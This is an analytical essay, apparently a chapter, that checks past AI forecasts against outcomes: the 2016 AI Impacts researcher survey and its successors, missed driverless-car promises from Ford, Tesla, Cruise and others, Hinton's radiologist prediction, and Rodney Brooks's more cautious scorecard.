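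OpenAI was therefore right in 2016 that environments would matter, but wrong to expect that a wide choice of them could replace prior knowledge. Singh's remark about human expertise was true of Go but a poor guide to everything else. The systems that came closest to general AI came from a fairly simple method that improved with more computation. Such improvement was one of Clune's main reasons for favouring his own approach, but these systems did not follow it, since people chose their design and supplied their data. Nor did anyone assemble them from dozens of separate components, as he thought the rest of the field was trying to do.

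The claim that an agent trained entirely from scratch could become generally intelligent remains untested at the scale its supporters might now ask for. OpenAI Five's training took about 7 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, roughly 300 times as many. Clune notes that evolution produced general intelligence without any human text, but he calls the computation it needed "unfathomable".

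## The 2016 survey of researchers, item by item

In May and June 2016, about two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a team led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers and, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, was the 16th "most discussed" paper in the world that year.

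The survey is easier to check than most of the old forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, because its answers put probabilities and years on fairly concrete tasks. The tasks include manual work, games, writing and mathematics, so the answers also show which kinds of task the researchers expected machines to master first, and they were most wrong about that order.

### How three answers became one date

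Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the leading venues for machine learning, and 352 of them replied (21%). People with strong views may be more likely to answer a survey, so the invitation didn't mention the topic. Respondents had spent less time in the field than a sample of people who hadn't replied, 8.6 years on average against 11.1, and had fewer citations. Neither seniority nor citations predicted when a researcher expected human-level AI, so these differences probably didn't bias the dates much.

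The survey took about 12 minutes. To keep it that short, the team showed each person only some of the questions, and each milestone received between 24 and 52 answers.

For each event, some respondents named the years by which they would give it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and others gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. The team turned the answers for each event into a single date in three steps.

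1. It fitted a gamma curve, F(t), to each respondent's answers. F(t) is the probability that the event has happened t years from now. It starts at zero and rises towards 1, and two adjustable numbers set its shape. The best fit is the one that minimises Σ (F(tₖ) − pₖ)², the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers.
2. It averaged the curves of all n respondents: A(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t).
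3. It read off the median, which is the t at which A(t) = 0.5.

Averaging respondents' curves can produce a median date that none of them gave. Suppose an optimist gives a milestone a 50% chance within 10 years, a sceptic gives it 50% within 100, and both have the simplest kind of gamma curve, F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the person's median. The averaged curve reaches 50% at 26 years. The optimist gives the milestone an 84% chance of happening by then, and the sceptic gives it 16%.

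The survey's main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The aggregate answer was 45 years, or 2061. It was 30 years for respondents with a first degree from Asia and 74 for those with one from North America. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls, so the final date depends partly on the analysts' choices.

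### Twelve of the milestones

The table covers twelve of the survey's 32 tasks. Each implied date is 2016 plus the survey's median number of years, rounded, and the outcomes are as of October 2026.

| Task | Median, years from 2016 | Implied date | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 3 | 2019 | No known program did this by 2019 | Apparently late |
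| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 5.6 | 2022 | A leading research robot took 90 to 120 seconds per garment in 2022 | Apparently late |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 6 | 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active players in 2019 | Cannot be resolved |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 8.2 | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex, 2021 | Early |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | 8.4 | 2024 | No known demonstration by 2024 | Apparently late |
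| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 9.6 | 2026 | GPT-4, 2023 | Early |
| Compose and produce a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 11.4 | 2027 | Programs produce complete songs, but the test depends on the market | Cannot be resolved |
| Beat the fastest humans over 5 km with a bipedal robot | 11.8 | 2028 | Humanoid robots have run half marathons since 2025 | Not yet due |
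| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as a human plays | 17.6 | 2034 | AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games | Not yet due |
| Write a New York Times best-seller | 33 | 2049 | No clear test so far | Not yet due |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 | 2050 | DeepSeek's mathematics model, 2025 | Early |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 43.4 | 2059 | Large claims from OpenAI in 2026 | Probably early |

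Three of the verdicts are "apparently late" because researchers were forecasting when a task would be feasible, not when someone would do it. In the 2023 edition of the survey, which kept these questions almost unchanged, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to" (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). A working system therefore proves that a task was feasible, and can show that researchers expected it too late. The lack of one is much weaker evidence that they expected it too early, since perhaps no big laboratory tried.

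The case that the forecast failed is strong for laundry, because robotics groups have worked on folding for many years and several companies want to sell a robot that does it well. SpeedFolding, a system described in 2022 by researchers in Berkeley and Karlsruhe, was a big improvement on earlier robots but folded only 30 to 40 garments an hour, or one every 90 to 120 seconds. A shop worker folds a T-shirt much faster. The case is weak for Angry Birds, because the richest laboratories had little reason to spend a year on it, even though there was an annual competition.

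The feasibility wording makes the StarCraft II forecast awkward to judge. AlphaStar was better than nearly all players in 2019, but the question was about the very best. DeepMind then moved on to other work, so nobody found out what another year would have produced. DeepMind probably could have met the target before 2022, which would make the researchers' forecast about right or a little pessimistic. The researchers also did reasonably well on poker. Their median forecast for a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker was 3.6 years, and in 2019 Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker.

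The two commercial milestones, the song and the novel, have a different problem: the questions require work "good enough" to reach a chart, but songs and books also reach charts because of fame, advertising and luck. In November 2025 a song by an AI-generated act topped Billboard's chart of country downloads, where a few thousand sales can be enough. Topping that chart is much easier than reaching the Top 40, and it is weak evidence of the song's quality either way. A program could already write a song of Top 40 standard that fails to chart because no label promotes it.

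The Go question is about learning efficiency. Lee Sedol had probably played about 50,000 games in his life, according to the survey. AlphaGo Zero played nearly a hundred times as many in its three-day run. Few people have tried to build a champion program under the survey's limit on training games, since computers can play extra games so easily.

The milestone for writing simple algorithms in Python was reached about three years before its median forecast. In 2021, OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained further on public code, was turning short descriptions into working Python functions. A strict judge could object that the question supposed the system would get only a specification of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, whereas Codex had been trained on a huge amount of code, surely including many versions of quicksort. The respondents probably imagined a program that would work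 out the algorithm rather than adapt one from its training data. Still, Codex's successors can clearly write simple algorithms.

The history essay also arrived roughly three years early. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, a test for American school students that includes essays. The question also required the essay to pass plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 were programs that searched for copied text. A language model's essay usually passes them because its wording is new. Schools now use other software meant to recognise AI writing, but the question didn't cover that.

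The biggest surprise is in mathematics, where the survey's median forecast for the Putnam milestone was 2050. The Putnam is a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, so hard that the typical score is often close to zero. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so the model might have seen solutions in training. However, AI systems had also reached gold level on new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, which makes it hard to attribute the result to memorization.

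The research milestone is more demanding. A system has to produce publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and choose which theorems to prove. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a survey that began among graduate students at MIT, records that someone announced an AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes in September 2026, just as the survey was going out. Navier–Stokes is a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a million-dollar prize. On 6 October OpenAI followed this with "Sharing AI progress in mathematics", a release of 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many come with computer-checkable proofs, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

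Mathematicians will need time to read all this and judge how much of it top journals would publish. It also isn't clear how much the model chose its own problems. Still, the median forecast was 2059, and these results would have to hold up remarkably badly for that date to look about right.

### How bad were the mathematics forecasts?

Researchers may have given some probability to an early success even when their median forecast missed by 25 years, and the HLMI answers allow a rough estimate of how much. The aggregate HLMI curve had a median of 45 years and a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years. If the Putnam curve had the same shape and a median of 33.8 years, the chance of success by late 2025 would have been roughly 15%. The same calculation gives a little over 10% for mathematics research by October 2026.

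Events with those probabilities happen fairly often. The two results also share a cause, the rapid progress of language models at reasoning, so they count as little more than one surprise. This evidence alone is too weak to call the researchers bad forecasters.

The researchers' overall count was good too, as Levermore found when he checked it in early 2023. They expected AI to manage 20 of the 32 tasks by mid-2026, and nearly all the language tasks among those 20 have become routine, including translating, transcribing speech, reading aloud and answering factual questions. But the total can be right even when the forecasts for individual tasks are wrong, if as many tasks come early as come late.

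### Hands before words

The researchers predicted that AI would fold laundry 28 years before it succeeded in the Putnam competition, and assemble any LEGO set 35 years before it produced publishable mathematics, but in both cases the mathematics came first.

One way to measure the error is to pair each of the two tasks that need a robot's hands (laundry and LEGO) with each of three that AI has clearly achieved using only text (Python, the history essay and the Putnam). In five of the six pairs, the researchers expected the manual task to be achieved first, but the text task came first, as far as public demonstrations show. They ordered only LEGO and Python correctly, forecasting Python 0.2 years earlier.

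Thirty people answered the laundry question and 45 answered the Putnam question. They were mostly different people, so it is possible that no one gave both dates. But random variation between two groups of that size is very unlikely to produce a gap of 28 years.

The five-kilometre race may be an exception among the physical tasks. It isn't forecast until 2028, and robots have gone from barely walking to running long distances in a few years. Running requires balance and power but not dexterity, while the tasks that have lagged require a robot to handle soft or fiddly objects it hasn't encountered before.

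The roboticist Hans Moravec had made this point in 1988, when he wrote that it was comparatively easy to get adult-level performance on intelligence tests from a computer, and much harder to get the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. AI researchers know this observation well as Moravec's paradox, so it's a little odd that several dozen of them gave answers that ignored it.

The respondents may have judged tasks by how hard they are for people, who find folding a shirt far easier than solving a Putnam problem. Research fashions of the time also suggested that physical skills would come before abstract ones, since some people at DeepMind and OpenAI expected agents to become intelligent by acting in richer and richer environments. Few people foresaw how much a model could learn from text, which includes an enormous number of essays, programs and proofs. There is no comparable record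 of how people move their fingers when they fold a shirt.

Later surveys suggest that researchers only partly changed their minds. In 2023, after GPT-4's release, they expected AI to prove publishable mathematical theorems in 22 years, down from 43 in the 2016 survey, and to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years. They still expected a robot to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house sooner, in 17 years.

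The 2023 survey also asked people to name one of the last occupations that machines would take over completely. The most common category was "computer and mathematical" jobs, with 91 answers, followed by jobs in the life, physical and social sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56) and management (49). After three years of rapid progress in programming and mathematics, the top answer looks like the same mistake.

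This result is more defensible than it looks, though. Only about one in eight of the 774 people who received this set of questions gave an answer in that category. Respondents had also just answered a question about when machines could replace AI researchers, which may have put such jobs in their minds. AI research could reasonably be put last, because machines that could do all of it could presumably soon work out how to automate any remaining jobs. Proving a theorem or writing a function is also only part of a mathematician's or programmer's job. The answers about wiring and theorems compare specific tasks, so they are better evidence that the error persisted.

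### The date for human-level AI

We can't yet judge the 2061 forecast for HLMI. HLMI didn't arrive by 2025, which is consistent with the 10% chance the 2016 respondents gave it. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, so we can see how researchers revised the date.

The table also shows answers to a second question, about the full automation of labor. Labor is fully automated when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

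| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved only from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts later changed the 2022 figure to 2060 after small corrections to the data and code. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, described the forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016 because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years were the time that had passed between the surveys.

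GPT-2, GPT-3, Codex and AlphaStar all appeared in the six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. They gave researchers plenty of reason to reconsider, but researchers did so only after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The 2022 survey had closed that August, and when AI Impacts asked again about 14 months later, in October 2023, the forecast date was 13 years earlier. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but according to Grace and colleagues this had no notable effect on opinion, so the earlier date reflects a change of mind among similar researchers.

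AI Impacts collected the fourth set of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The HLMI date moved earlier again, by five years, to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results. The response rate was only 10%, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the venues used to find respondents. The answers were also well over a year old when published and predate the Olympiad and Putnam results.

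A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now, so a date that keeps moving in one direction suggests that the earlier forecasts missed something. Three revisions, one of them tiny, are weak evidence of this, and the researchers may have overreacted to ChatGPT in 2023. But the evidence since then gives little reason to think 2060 was closer to the truth than 2047.

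### Other surveys, other definitions

Two other teams surveyed AI researchers between the first two AI Impacts surveys. In 2018 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues questioned people at three AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that within 25 years (by 2043) AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and that within 50 years (by 2068) it could automate 99% of them.

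In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The aggregate answer was 2060, close to the answers AI Impacts got in 2016 and 2022 to a different question. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that Zhang's team reworded many questions and changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Under AI Impacts' definition, machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That should take longer to achieve than Zhang's 90% threshold, so AI Impacts' dates should have been noticeably later.

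Gruetzemacher's and Zhang's teams ran surveys a year apart that both asked about roughly 90% of paid work, yet the answers differ by 17 years. They recruited different people and worded their questions differently, and no one can separate the effects of those two differences using only the published figures.

Answers are much closer when the wording stays the same. In 2017 Toby Walsh asked people from other parts of the field a question almost identical to AI Impacts'. According to Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

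### The same question asked twice

AI Impacts' own surveys provide a cleaner test because respondents received different wordings at random. In 2023, respondents asked about HLMI gave it a 50% chance by 2047, while those asked about full automation of labor gave that a 50% chance by 2116.

The respondents put full automation 69 years after HLMI, and it is hard to see how both dates could be right. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks that make up any job. Full automation should therefore arrive at about the same time as HLMI, or slightly before it if some tasks belong to no job.

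The answers about AI researchers' own work are also inconsistent. In 2016 respondents expected the job of AI researcher to be automated in 80 to 124 years, depending on the region where they had studied. Yet respondents as a whole expected machines to be better than humans at every task, which would include AI research, in 45 years.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They suggest several possibilities.

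- The HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the full automation question didn't. Some respondents may have allowed for wars or other disasters.
- Before giving a date for full automation, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about difficult cases may have pushed their answers later.
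- The word "occupation" may have made people think of physical work, while "task" did not.
- Some people may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to "think feasibility, not adoption".

How others have read the results gives some support to the last explanation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which is the reading that the survey questions were meant to rule out. If specialists in these forecasts can read it that way, a busy researcher answering the questionnaire could easily do the same.

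Adoption cannot explain the second framing effect, because both versions of the question concern the same event. Half of the 2023 respondents were given fixed probabilities ("In how many years will there be a 50% chance of this?"), and the other half were given fixed years ("How likely is this within 20 years?"). A person with a settled view would give answers that fit the same curve either way. For HLMI, the fixed-probability group gave a median of 17 years (2040), while the fixed-year group's answers implied 34 years (2057).

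The famous 2047 date comes from giving the two groups equal weight. Grace and colleagues averaged them because nobody knows which format produces better forecasts. That is sensible, but the published date therefore falls between two groups whose forecasts differed by a factor of two for reasons unrelated to AI. The difference may arise because respondents treat the numbers in a question as hints. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may take 50 years to be a normal wait.

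### Are these dates beliefs?

These effects suggest that many respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out while answering the survey. In 2016, 33% of respondents said they had thought only "a little" or "very little" about when HLMI would arrive. The respondents were experts in machine learning but had no particular training in forecasting and, as Armstrong and Sotala might add, had never received feedback on a forecast like this one.

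The answers do carry some information, though the change between two surveys is better evidence of what researchers thought than the date in either one. If the answers were pure noise, an average over 1,714 people would hardly move from one year to the next unless the questions changed. Instead, it moved 13 years on the same wording. Even the question format that drew later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022. So researchers did come to expect faster progress, whichever way the survey asked them.

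Changes in the forecasts between 2022 and 2023 give another reason to doubt that the HLMI date rests on a detailed picture of the future. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full automation date moved 48 years earlier, but the dates for the 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of only one year, and 11 of them moved later. Someone who estimated HLMI by thinking through what machines still had to learn would normally change the HLMI and task dates together. These researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI much more than their view of particular tasks.

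## Driverless cars and radiologists: dates missed from 2018 to 2021

The surveyed researchers' date for human-level AI is still decades away. In the same few years, Hinton made a forecast about radiologists, and executives at car and technology companies made forecasts of their own, all with much nearer deadlines that have now passed.

The forecasters all expected AI to take over work people were already doing. Driverless cars were late mainly because the technology wasn't reliable enough. Software for reading medical images improved faster, but radiologists do much more than read images, and hospitals kept ordering more scans.

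### Six promises about driverless cars

In 2016 people generally used "driverless car" to mean a car that could complete a trip with nobody on board ready to take over. Engineers call this level 4 automation if the car can do it only in certain areas or weather, and level 5 if it can do it anywhere.

Ford made one of the clearest promises in an August 2016 press release, which Electrek (2016) reproduced. It said it intended to deliver a "high-volume, fully autonomous vehicle for ride sharing in 2021". The car would have no steering wheel or pedals, according to Durbin's *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (2016).

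A month later John Zimmer, co-founder and president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, went further, writing in *Lyft Co-Founder* that driverless fleets "will account for the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years". He also expected private car ownership to "all but end" in major US cities by 2025, Fortune (2016) reported.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made two of the best-known promises. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020.

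General Motors told investors in November 2017 that Cruise, its driverless-car company, would launch a commercial taxi service in dense cities in 2019. In March 2018 Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, said it would open a driverless taxi service to the public later that year. Waymo had the best reason to be confident, because it had already run test cars near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel.

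| Promise | At the deadline | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive | A Tesla owner reported a coast-to-coast drive in December 2025, supervising throughout |
| Waymo: public driverless taxis in 2018 | Taxis for selected riders, with staff at the wheel | More than 500,000 paid rides a week |
| Cruise: commercial service in 2019 | Test cars with safety drivers | Closed |
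| Musk: a million robotaxis in 2020 | None | About 1,500 registered in Texas |
| Ford: high-volume driverless car in 2021 | Test cars with safety drivers | Ford gave up the plan in 2022 |
| Zimmer: most Lyft rides by 2021 | People drove almost all of them | People still drive most of them |

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, keeps a chart of twenty forecasts that executives had made by 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he reports that eighteen were due by the end of 2025 and that none had come true. He judges strictly, but all six promises in the table fail even by a generous standard. The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 were more cautious than the executives, with a median date of 2027 for truck driving.

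Waymo has come closest to doing what it said it would. It opened a service without safety drivers to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, about two years late. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026), which counts 15 markets. That is a large business, but it is small compared with Zimmer's forecast. Waymo's weekly rides equal about 3% of the roughly 16 million that Lyft alone provided each week in 2024.

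Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. By November 2026 it had 1,507 vehicles on Texas's register for driverless operation and Waymo had 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Tesla's registered cars may not all be carrying passengers, but even if they were, they would be about 0.15% of the million that Musk promised for 2020. He had expected most of that million to be customers' own cars, turned into taxis by a software update.

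Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, and Brooks calls it the first leader in the field. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a woman along the road after another car hit her, and Cruise was not entirely open about what happened. General Motors suspended the service within weeks and shut it down in December 2024.

### Demonstration and reliability

Musk's promised coast-to-coast drive would have been weak evidence of whether a Tesla could replace a driver. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a van that did 98% of the steering while they worked the pedals, but nobody was close to selling a driverless car at the time. The last 2% was the hardest to automate, and a single trip couldn't show how much work that would take.

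A driverless car can complete a long demonstration drive and still be far too dangerous to sell. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Suppose a driverless car has one per 100,000 miles, a thousand times as often. If crashes happen at random at an average rate of r per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). The car's chance of crossing the country, about 2,800 miles, without a fatal crash is therefore e^(−0.028), or 97%.

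The same formula gives the distance a company's cars must drive to show, with 95% confidence, that they have fatal crashes no more often than human drivers do. If the cars have no fatal crashes, they must drive far enough that a fleet with the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of having none.

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = 3.0 and n = 300 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need almost 14 years to cover the required distance. One fatal crash along the way would raise that distance to about 474 million miles.

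Proving that the cars are slightly better than people takes much longer. If the cars really have 20% fewer fatal crashes, they would have about 54 in 6.8 billion miles, compared with about 68 for people. The number for people would vary by about 8 either way through luck alone, so a gap of 14 would give the company an even chance of passing the same test.

Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles on public roads, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. When it promised a public service in 2018, it therefore had at most a thirtieth of the 300 million miles needed for the easiest version of this proof, and most of them were driven with a safety driver. By November 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to TechRadar's *Waymo pulls robotaxis from US highways*. Even with a perfect record, that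 distance would be just short of what the proof requires. The older miles are also evidence about older software, since Waymo keeps changing it.

Companies can assess safety sooner by counting less serious crashes, which happen much more often. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), Tesla reported no injuries in a little over three million driverless miles between January and October 2026 and estimated that people would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. If that estimate is right, a fleet only as safe as people would have had about a one in 9,000 chance of having no injury crashes. However, Tesla chose the comparison and has an interest in the result. Tesla's cars also hit no pedestrians or cyclists, according to the same report, but people would have hit an average of only about 0.5 over that distance, so a fleet no safer than people would have hit none almost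 60% of the time.

### Rare situations

Most driving is routine, and by 2016 several companies had cars that could do the routine parts well. The hard part is handling events that any one driver seldom sees, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. If there are 10,000 kinds of odd event and each occurs once in 10 million miles, a car will meet one about every 1,000 miles. Engineers who prepare the car for 100 of these kinds have dealt with only 1% of the problem. A car that learns from recorded driving has the same difficulty, because the recordings contain very few examples of each kind.

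Brooks describes one such event outside his house in San Francisco. A delivery truck had stopped on a steep, narrow street, and the driver was lowering a pallet that stuck out past the side of the truck. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked towards it until it backed up, but it tried twice more. A person would have understood that the truck was unloading and would have turned round. Brooks thinks the car eventually contacted a remote worker, who told it which way to go.

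Waymo employs people who look at images from its cars and send the cars instructions, but don't steer them. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that this was safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had prepared them for smaller power cuts, but this time they sent more requests at once than the staff could handle. Stationary Waymos blocked intersections, and the company paused its service.

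In November 2026 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. On 5 November three of them had entered a construction area closed to vehicles, and the next day one tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It had already withdrawn from them in May after other safety incidents, and Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) mentions a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles in June.

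Waymo maintains that its cars crash far less often than people do, and Sataua (2026) contrasts that claim with the ban in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Both the company and the regulator could be right. The cars can have a low average crash rate over hundreds of millions of miles, most of them on ordinary streets, and still be dangerous to the few people who work on closed freeway lanes at night. Unlike one person's misreading of a construction sign, a software mistake can also repeat across many cars, because every Waymo runs much the same software. Three of them went into the same closed area.

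### What Hinton said, and what happened to radiologists

In 2016, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote "that's already over the edge of the cliff" but hasn't yet looked down. *The Prediction That Failed* (2026) quotes him as then saying, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. Fortune (2026) adds that he allowed ten years at most.

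By his first deadline, in 2021, AI had outperformed radiologists on some narrow tasks. In 2020, for example, a Google system did better than six of them on a set of mammograms. But no system could read the full range of scans a hospital receives. The US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled devices had more than 700 entries for radiology by the end of 2024, though many of these perform tasks such as sharpening images or measuring organs. In 2026 Hinton put the number of approved systems that interpret scans at about a hundred.

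Meanwhile, the number of active radiologists in the United States rose by about 10% in ten years, according to Fortune, somewhat faster than the population. Their pay reaches $571,000 a year.

Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in his prediction about radiologists and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He went further in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, where he called it "a bad prediction" and gave two reasons.

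The first was that demand for health care is elastic, meaning that people use more of it when it gets cheaper. The radiologist's time is a good part of the cost of a scan, so if AI helps radiologists read faster, each scan costs less and doctors order more of them. Hinton had assumed that greater efficiency would reduce the number of radiologists.

Hinton had also misunderstood the job, because his model for a radiologist was one former student. This man had a medical degree, wrote a physics doctorate with Hinton, and then became a radiologist. Hinton said he "didn't particularly like people" and did nothing but interpret scans.

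His admission is unusually frank, but he seems to remember a slightly different forecast. He told the interviewer he had predicted that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years, but in 2016 he said that deep learning would do better than radiologists. He also called the occasion "just a lecture at a hospital". He may have made the forecast more than once, but the well-known recording comes from a Toronto start-up programme's event, where Gans heard him.

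### Late technology, wider jobs and growing demand

A forecast that AI will replace a group of workers can fail because the technology is late, because the work includes more than the task AI has learned, or because people want more of the service once AI makes it cheaper. One way to separate these causes is to ask whether the forecast would have come true if the technology had arrived on time.

If Ford's cars could have driven as reliably as a person in 2021, the company could have put a large fleet on the road, subject to cost and regulation. Running a fleet takes slightly more than driving. Waymo pays gig workers around $20 to do things like close a door that a passenger has left open, and other people clean the cars and plug them in. Paying for such work reduces profit, and Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the business succeeds. But these costs weren't why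 Ford, Cruise and Tesla missed their dates.

Automating diagnosis would not eliminate the need for radiologists. Gans reports that diagnosis takes up only about a third of their time. They spend more of it supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors and sometimes with patients, teaching, and deciding which kind of scan a patient needs. If AI took over all the diagnosis in a department of 30 radiologists, there would still be enough work for 20 of them.

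Growing demand can then make up the rest. If the number of scans rises by 50% and the other work rises with it, the department needs 30 radiologists again. If scans rise by 65%, it needs 33, matching the profession's 10% growth. AI has taken over much less than that. If it saves a quarter of the time spent on diagnosis, the department needs 27.5 radiologists, and a 20% rise in scans raises that to 33.

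Hinton is probably right that demand grew, but his explanation needs more evidence. Scans were becoming more common before AI affected radiology, partly because populations were ageing and scanners were improving. Also, in the United States, the fee for reading a scan doesn't automatically fall when software saves the radiologist time. More scans could therefore have kept radiologists busy even if AI had never made reading them cheaper.

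Radiology forecasts also failed partly because the technology was late. AI still can't read all scans alone. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that even a system that is better on average makes some mistakes a radiologist wouldn't. Someone then has to check many correct answers to find an occasional wrong one. Gans mentions that insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one fault could harm many patients at once. California's regulators had a similar reason to worry about Waymo.

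Hinton now uses elasticity in new forecasts. He expects AI to replace everyone in call centres, though he gave no date this time. His reason is that cheaper calls won't make people complain much more often about their bills. His interviewer replied that when AI handles the simple requests, companies let their staff spend longer on the difficult ones. If that is typical, Hinton may again be treating the most routine part of a job as the whole job.

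### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated forecasts about driverless cars, robots and space travel, and promised to review them every January until 2050. Most were in the form "no earlier than" a certain year. Many readers thought him very pessimistic. The table shows six of his forecasts for the United States.

| Event | Brooks's forecast | Position in late 2026 |
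|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | No earlier than 2021 | Correct, though Waymo opened in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major cities | No earlier than 2025 | Correct |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | No earlier than 2028 | 13 to 15 areas, depending on who is counting |
| Taxis that can pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offered something very close in San Francisco by 2024 |
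| A major city reserves a sizeable area for driverless cars | Between 2027 and 2031 | No known plans |
| Electric cars reach 30% of car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |

Brooks's forecasts were much more accurate than the executives'. He attributes this to thinking separately about how fast researchers have new ideas, how fast hype grows, and how fast companies can deploy a technology at scale. He thinks many people assume these speeds are the same. The executives of 2016 had seen impressive progress in research, and the deployment dates they gave would have required almost everything else to go equally fast.

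Counting correct answers makes Brooks's record look more impressive than it is, because a "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the date given. Someone who said "no earlier than 2100" about every new technology would rarely be wrong but would not help anyone plan a business. Brooks also gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him. His forecasts deserve credit mainly because prominent people were publicly predicting the opposite and backing those predictions with their companies' money.

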